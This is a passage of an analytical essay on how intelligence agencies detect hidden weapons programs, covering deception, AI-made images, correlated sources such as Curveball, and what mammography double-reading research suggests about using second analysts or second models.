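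Publishing the correction was controversial because it exposed the earlier error. Bruce thinks this is one reason work on deception has little support inside intelligence agencies. The CIA dropped the course after about six years, citing a lack of interest.

Too much suspicion also does harm. James Angleton, the CIA's chief of counterintelligence until 1974, believed that Soviet deception was all-pervasive, and the damage this caused left many officers unwilling to take deception seriously later. Before the Iraq war, suspicion led to a false accusation. According to Time's summary of a declassified CIA review, analysts believed Saddam Hussein was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) gave Iraq's hidden weapons as a current example of how states mislead one another. After the invasion, investigators found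 no such stockpiles.

Analysts who assume that a state can hide almost anything have in effect set the sensitivity of a search at 5 percent. A clean search then leaves their 10 percent suspicion unchanged, as does every clean search after it, so the error persists.

### Real and AI-made photographs

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-made picture that showed a railway bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail stopped the trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce an experiment with 32 US government analysts.

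Each analyst judged 40 pictures of people, half of them AI-made, then had 30 minutes of training and judged 40 more. Before the training they were right 72 percent of the time, recognizing 78 percent of the AI-made pictures but mistaking 33 percent of the real photographs for fakes. In earlier research, members of the public scored about 75 percent on the larger collection that most of the pictures came from.

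A table in the paper suggests that training raised accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points overall, with gains of about 8 points on AI-made pictures and 3 on real photographs. The paper instead reports a gain of 9 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), mainly on real photographs. One group of analysts judged set A before the training and set B afterward, while the other group did the reverse. Accuracy rose by about 1 point in one group and 10 in the other, and the reported 9 points is the difference between those two gains. Because both groups were trained, that difference mostly reflects set A being easier. Averaging the two gains cancels out the difference in difficulty and gives the lower estimate. A separate analysis in the paper, which averages over the groups, confirms that analysts got better at telling real pictures from AI-made ones.

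It's unclear how well this applies to weapons monitoring. The pictures showed people instead of buildings or satellite scenes, half of them were fake, and the fakes came from older image generators. An analyst with the same error rates who reviewed 1,000 images, ten of them fake, would reject about eight of the fakes and 327 of the real images. The low-prevalence effect would probably reduce both numbers.

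Software can't yet replace people in detecting fake images. Kamali and colleagues cite a benchmark of images circulating online on which the leading open-source detectors had F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.77, and they note that cropping or compressing an image makes detectors less accurate. An analyst who doubts a photograph of a foreign laboratory usually can't send someone to look, as Network Rail could with the bridge.

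### Poisoned open sources

A dozen reports that agree may be more dangerous than a single fake picture. According to Bruce, White House staff noticed in the early 1980s that themes in Soviet propaganda aimed at Western academics and journalists were also appearing in secret American intelligence reports. If the KGB was supplying both the journalists and the spies, their agreement was weak evidence, even though it looked like strong confirmation.

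Two correlated alerts are much weaker evidence than two independent ones, and a deceiver can create the correlation on purpose. If AI is used to scan open sources for hints of biological weapons work, a language model could count a planted claim that many websites copy as many separate confirmations, and a short summary could leave out the details that would reveal the common origin. A state can also use the fear of fakes to discredit true reports. The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* observes that recent accusations about chemical attacks and illicit biological research typically set off an argument in which one side calls the allegations fake and the other defends them. A state could easily push analysts who already reject a third of genuine photographs to reject even more.

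### Losing a source

Denial leaves analysts with less data, which should make them less certain. In 2020, Terry Busch, technical director of a data-analysis program at the Defense Intelligence Agency, described an experiment in which the agency tested whether it does. Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* reports that four analysts and a machine-learning system had to decide whether a certain ship was in American waters. With all the data, they agreed that it was. The experimenters then removed the worldwide ship-tracking feed, which left mostly social media posts and other open reports. The machine's confidence fell more than the analysts' did, although it still rated its answer as probably right.

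This fits Friedman's finding that national security officials are overconfident, but it is weak evidence because the results were preliminary and concerned one ship. If the ship was in American waters, the analysts who stayed confident were right. Comparing how well the analysts and the machine judged their confidence would require many ships, including some outside American waters. Busch also credited the machine's caution partly to the people who built it.

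The experiment also leaves out the hostile intent behind denial. The experimenters removed the feed for reasons unrelated to the ship's location, whereas a government removes information because of what it would show. The disappearance of a source can therefore be evidence, and a system that only becomes less certain when it loses a source will miss that evidence. Busch also worried that a machine can "retrain itself to error", which could happen to a system that learned from planted reports.

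### When hiding fails

People who want to use the screening evidence can reply that hiding a weapons program is hard. According to Godson and Wirtz, a state that wants to deceive successfully must have a coherent plan that many ministries follow, understand what its target is ready to believe, have channels for the false story, and find out whether the target has accepted it. Each additional person involved could also defect.

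Attempts to hide a site can leave traces that help expose it. The Soviet Union disguised two underground command centers as research facilities, and a US Air Force group exposed them in the early 1980s by comparing ten years of satellite images. Iraq's rush to empty Tarmiya showed that the building mattered. When Syria demolished what remained of its reactor, it uncovered concrete structures that matched photographs taken inside the reactor.

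Software should be good at comparing new images with old ones, and a state cannot alter pictures that another country already has. But the archive has to go back far enough, and the only high-quality older image of the Syrian building showed it already finished on the outside.

Using several kinds of sensor helps much more if the state's concealment doesn't work against all of them. The table starts from a 10 percent chance that the state has a program and shows the chance that remains if no sensor raises an alarm. Each sensor has 95 percent specificity and 90 percent sensitivity, or 30 percent sensitivity where concealment works against it. The calculation treats the sensors' errors as independent.

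| Silent sensors | No concealment | Concealment works against one | Concealment works against all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 4.3% |

One sensor can make up for another's failure only if the two fail for different reasons. A false roof hides a building from every camera overhead, so ten satellites may be worth little more than one. A defector's report or a swab test for nuclear material gives a much more independent check.

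The reply is therefore strongest for large nuclear plants, which need many workers and handle material that leaves detectable particles. It is much weaker for biological weapons. The Soviet program was huge, yet outsiders learned its full size only from defectors, and a state running a small program in one vaccine laboratory would have far less to hide.

Signs of hiding are also ambiguous, because companies keep secrets from competitors and armies conceal ordinary bases. If 60 percent of weapons sites and 10 percent of harmless guarded sites show such signs, finding them raises the probability that a site is for weapons from 10 percent to 40 percent. If 30 percent of the harmless sites show them, the probability rises only to 18 percent. An agency could measure the rate among harmless sites by examining satellite images of secure sites in its own country, where it can find out what each one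 is for.

Finding signs of a weapons program may not be enough if governments would rather not act on them. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany found violations of the limits on its armed forces but no convincing proof that they were systematic, and the Allies accepted the innocent explanations they were given. Godson and Wirtz quote a British naval inspector who told his German counterpart that nothing the German had said was true, but he had said it so cleverly that the inspectors were "in a position to believe" him.

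## Second readers and what intelligence has instead

One analyst may accept a government's innocent explanation for a suspicious building when another would doubt it. Breast-screening programs that use double reading have a second person read every mammogram, and their records show how much the second reader adds.

### How double reading works

English readers work through mammograms in batches of 30 to 50 women, at about two women a minute, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014). The readers are radiologists, specially trained radiographers or breast clinicians. Two of them read each batch separately and decide whether to recall each woman. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, which is called arbitration. A computer system stores both readers' decisions and the results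 of any later tests.

Clinics differ on whether the second reader may see the first opinion. The English software can hide the opinion and show only that it exists, but in one large set of records, the second reader could see it for about two-thirds of the women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed about 75 percent of the time if the opinion was visible and 70 percent if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the opinion made no difference.

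How much a second reader helps depends on whether the two miss the same cancers. If each reader misses a share *m* of cancers, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The table assumes two readers who each miss 20 percent of cancers. A correlation of 0 means their misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they miss the same cancers.

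| Correlation between misses | Cancers that both readers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 20% |

The rule for settling disagreements matters just as much. With a correlation of 0.5, a clinic that recalls every woman either reader flags will miss 12 percent of cancers. A clinic that recalls only women both readers flag will miss 28 percent, more than a single reader would. The first rule also produces more false alarms, which arbitration is meant to remove.

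### What the second reader adds in practice

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examined the records of 805,206 English women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76 percent of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19 percent. Arbitration cut the final figure to 4.08 percent. The second reader alone flagged 627 of the 7,055 cancers found, or about 9 percent. Double reading therefore found more cancers than the first reader would have found alone, with fewer recalls. The extra cancers tended to be smaller and less aggressive, so some might never have done harm.

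Without arbitration, detecting the extra cancers brings more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in 99,013 Dutch screenings, the second reader's additional recalls detected 82 more cancers and produced 530 more false alarms.

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) put sensitivity at 83 percent with double reading and 75 percent with single reading. They also estimated that double reading would reduce the cancers that appear between screenings from 220 to 172 per 100,000 mammograms. Most of this evidence comes from X-ray film, which clinics have largely replaced. The guidelines panel split on how much double reading helps, with ten voting for "small" and nine for "moderate".

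Mammography readers' misses are far from independent. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, used only cases from England in which the second reader could not see the first opinion. Among women who had been screened before, 5,577 had a cancer diagnosed at that screening, before the next one, or at the next one. Both readers had cleared 2,464 of these women, or 44 percent. If their misses had been independent, both would have cleared 24 percent.

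Many of the cancers found at the next screening, three years later, were probably invisible or absent the first time. If we leave them out, the published counts imply that both readers passed between 10 and 19 percent of the other 3,460 women with cancer, compared with 3 to 7 percent if their misses had been independent. That is a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 between the readers' misses. Some of these cancers must also have been impossible to see at the time, so extra readers would not have found them.

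### Changing the order, and planting targets

In England, the two readers of each batch of mammograms used to go through it in the same order. If they got tired toward the end, both would be least accurate for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy on nearly 1.2 million women at 46 centers. A computer randomly assigned each batch either to be read in the same order by both readers or to be read in reverse order by the second reader.

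Having the two readers view the mammograms in opposite orders made no detectable difference. They found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87 percent when they were the same, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The readers also disagreed about equally often in both groups.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same trial, suggests why. Readers found cancers at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 women, while their recall rate fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent. There was little shared fatigue for the new order to correct. Readers could choose when to take breaks, so the result may not hold for an analyst on a fixed shift.

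Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tried replacing the second reader. They used the time saved to show the remaining reader many extra images that contained a target, with feedback on each. This raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, which should have kept the reader from becoming too reluctant to report one.

In the more realistic of Chen and Howe's two experiments, people searched for fuzzy ovals that imitated tumors. With the method, they found more targets than under double reading, but the false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20 percent, and they were no better at telling targets from other things. The other experiment, which used letters, gave slightly more encouraging but unclear results. Chen and Howe concluded that the method did not deserve a clinical trial.

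Most participants were students, and only seven pairs served as double readers in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. The results are evidence against replacing a second reader with planted targets, but an agency can still test its analysts with a few of them, far fewer than the experiments used.

### Review inside agencies

Intelligence agencies routinely review their own work and each other's. American analysts coordinate their drafts with colleagues and other agencies, and a manager reviewed each of the Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored. These reviews aren't blind, because the reviewer starts with the first analyst's conclusion.

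An agency can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favored view, or a red team to think and act like the adversary. In research summarized in notes on *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a devil's advocate did not necessarily prompt people to reexamine their views. A colleague who has been told to disagree may be easy to ignore. Red teams can produce firmer evidence by hiding something and counting how often others find it, as the airport testers did with mock bombs.

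Safeguards analysts can ask a colleague about a doubtful software mark, but this leaves the unmarked places unchecked. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to double reading because it requires at least two approved laboratories to analyze any samples that inspectors send away. But the laboratories identify chemicals and do not decide what a factory is for.

None of these public accounts describes a second analyst judging the same evidence before learning the first analyst's answer, though agencies may do this in classified work and the IAEA may do it internally.

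Review after publication can itself be suspected of bias. According to *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, the CIA retracted or revised 19 reports after a presidential advisory board examined hundreds of them. The agency said it was removing bias, but several former officials questioned its reasons. Reviewers who know a report's conclusion and can choose which reports to challenge will find it hard to prove that they judged only the reasoning.

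### Scoring rival explanations

The best-known formal check on an analyst's reasoning is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then chooses the explanation with the fewest negative points. Here is how the method might have worked for Iraq's aluminum tubes, with invented ratings.

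| Evidence | Tubes for centrifuges | Tubes for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Same size and alloy as Iraq's declared rocket | −2 | +2 |
| Would make poor centrifuge rotors | −1 | 0 |
| Unusually precise specifications | +1 | −1 |
| One tube spun successfully at high speed | +1 | +1 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−3** | **−1** |

The table favors rockets, and the spin test doesn't change the totals. However, the method can't supply evidence that nobody has looked for, such as the Medusa rocket's specifications, which the CIA declined to get.

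The scoring is also flawed because it ignores evidence that supports an explanation, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. An explanation with four ratings of +2 and one of −2 loses to one with four ratings near zero and one of −1. Dhami and colleagues (2019) note that the method also ignores base rates, so it can depart from Bayes' rule when some explanations are much likelier than others at the start. This is a serious flaw for weapons sites, because an innocent explanation is nearly always far likelier before anyone looks at the evidence.

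Structured techniques are nonetheless part of normal training. Mandel and colleagues write that a 2004 American law made them mandatory in intelligence work. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, still recommend combining them with forecasting methods.

Mandel and colleagues ran one of the few controlled tests with working analysts. They randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn and use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues, such as whether he spoke a certain language. Those who used the method were better at judging which clues were informative, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's.

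Earlier results were mixed. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment by Lehner and others in which the method reduced confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes) among non-analysts but not among analysts. The notes on structured techniques describe a study at a military intelligence college in which a form of hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one of two experiments. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel observe that earlier tests gave participants numerical evidence they could assume was accurate, and that analysts seldom have such evidence. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith in which the method did not reduce confirmation bias.

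In the British experiment, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, for instance by making them add up to 100 percent, and then averaged them across analysts. Together, these two steps cut the average error by 61 percent. This is the experiment's best argument for something like double reading, because averaging helps most when people have made different mistakes. But the gain might be much smaller when analysts judge the purpose of a real building, because the tribe problem had a correct answer that anyone could calculate from the numbers supplied.

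### Analysts who work with AI

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative, and may pass on any errors when they share their work. This could weaken ordinary coordination between agencies. If five offices ask the same language model about a draft before commenting on it, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than one office's opinion.

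There is little experimental evidence on how to prevent this. The closest recent experiments concern military targeting. "Black Box Warfare" tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI for Military Support* (2026). The participants were too reluctant to use the aid's advice, especially when a strike might harm many civilians. Explaining the advice reduced this reluctance.

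Rejecting good advice can be disastrous too. In an example from Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. But explanations that make people more willing to accept a computer's advice could do harm when the advice is wrong. The half-hour course that Kamali and colleagues gave American analysts taught them to recognize AI-made pictures, not to find what software had missed, so it doesn't fill the gap either.

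### One source, almost 100 reports

Two readers who work separately can still rely on the same bad evidence. Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and described mobile factories for making biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on it.

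In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. The Silberman-Robb commission later found that nearly all the information about mobile factories had come from a source code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already judged one of the few other sources, a defector, to be a fabricator, but had not withdrawn his report.

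Counting reports from one source as independent can greatly overstate the probability that a weapons program exists. Suppose an analyst starts by giving the program a 10 percent chance of existing, and each report is three times as likely if it exists as if it doesn't. Five independent reports would raise the probability to 96 percent. If all five come from one person, they should raise it only to 25 percent, the same as a single report.

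An analyst who read those reports without seeing anyone else's conclusion would have been independent of the first analyst but would still have relied on Curveball. Double reading guards against mistakes in interpreting evidence, but catching a fabricator requires a separate check on where each report came from. An analyst who doesn't know that five reports share a source can't correct for it.

### A second reading of machine flags

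Suppose software examines 10,000 satellite images a month and flags 500. To copy double reading, an agency would have a second analyst judge the flagged images without seeing the software's marks or the first analyst's opinion. But a second analyst who received only flagged images would know that the software had found something in every one, so the agency would have to mix in unflagged images, perhaps another 500.

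A random set would almost never contain a weapons site, so the agency should include some images that scored just below the software's cutoff and a few old or edited images of known sites. It should also keep some random images, since the software may give a well-hidden site a very low score.

The analysts should record their answers before they discuss the case, so that neither can adopt the other's view unnoticed. The agency then needs a rule for settling disagreements, and the right rule depends on the next step. One analyst's suspicion should be enough to order another image, but accusing a government should require both analysts to agree, or a third person to decide after reading both analysts' reasons.

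American intelligence estimates can already record dissent, as the one on Iraq did when agencies disagreed about the aluminum tubes. Double reading would add a count of disagreements across all cases, including routine ones. That count would show which kinds of site cause disagreement and whether one analyst flags far more than the rest.

The rate at which two readers agree is easy to misread when targets are rare. Mammogram readers in England agreed on 97 percent of women who had been screened before, but nearly all of those were women neither reader wanted to recall. Of the 16,208 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, they agreed on only 46 percent. An agency that reported its analysts' overall agreement rate would make them look far more consistent than they are on the cases that matter, those that at least one analyst flags.

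It would also be tempting to use the disagreements to estimate how many sites both analysts missed. If misses are independent, this number is

(*found only by A* × *found only by B*) ÷ *found by both*

For the English women with cancer, the formula estimates that both readers passed 211 × 338 ÷ 2,564, or about 28. Quinn and colleagues' follow-up figures imply that both readers had passed at least 347 women whose cancers appeared before the next screening. A weapons agency has no such follow-up, so it would have only the formula's estimate, which could be far too low.

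### Can another model be the second reader?

Software has replaced a second reader with some success. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* describes a British trial in which one reader with an older detection program found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. The single reader with the program recalled 3.9 percent of women, and the two readers recalled 3.4 percent. The newer Swedish trial went further by using software to determine which women needed a second reader.

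Those programs worked alongside people, who probably make different mistakes from software. Two models that learned from the same images are likely to share mistakes, because they lack the same examples and learned from the same wrong labels. If no training image shows a reactor without a cooling tower, both models may miss such a reactor, even if the models are built differently.

An agency could test whether two models miss the same sites by running both on images that contain known sites. If each model misses 20 sites out of 100, independent models would both miss about four. If they both miss 16, the correlation between their misses is 0.75, and adding the second model reduces the misses only from 20 to 16. The test covers only the kinds of site in the images, though, and the models might share more of their misses on other kinds.

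If the first model reads satellite images, a second model that uses different evidence, such as purchase records, should be more independent of it than another satellite-image model would be. The Curveball problem also applies, because two language models from different companies may both draw on the same planted story.

### The cost in experts

A radiologist needs about half a minute to read a woman's mammograms. If an analyst needs ten minutes per image, a second reading of 1,000 images a month takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Judging purpose takes far longer. If each flag requires a day of research, assessing all 500 flags a second time would occupy about 25 analysts. An agency could therefore have many images read twice, but would have to reserve a second judgment of purpose for cases that might lead to an inspection or an accusation.

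Not every second reader of images has to be a senior specialist. *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in performance between radiologists and trained radiographers in the English program. The European Commission's experts noted that double reading helps more when the readers are less experienced.

Saving time by double-reading only some cases works if the agency chooses the right ones. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* compared three ways of reading the mammograms of 28,636 Spanish women. Single reading found 137 cancers, and double reading found 148. Double reading only the mammograms of women new to screening found 138, only one more than single reading.

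Good arbitrators may be the hardest people to find. The English program's *Arbitration guidance* describes arbitration as a different skill from reading, developed through experience and continuous feedback. An agency could use known facilities to give its arbitrators feedback on whether a building is a reactor. It would have much less evidence for choosing who should settle a disagreement about what the reactor is for.
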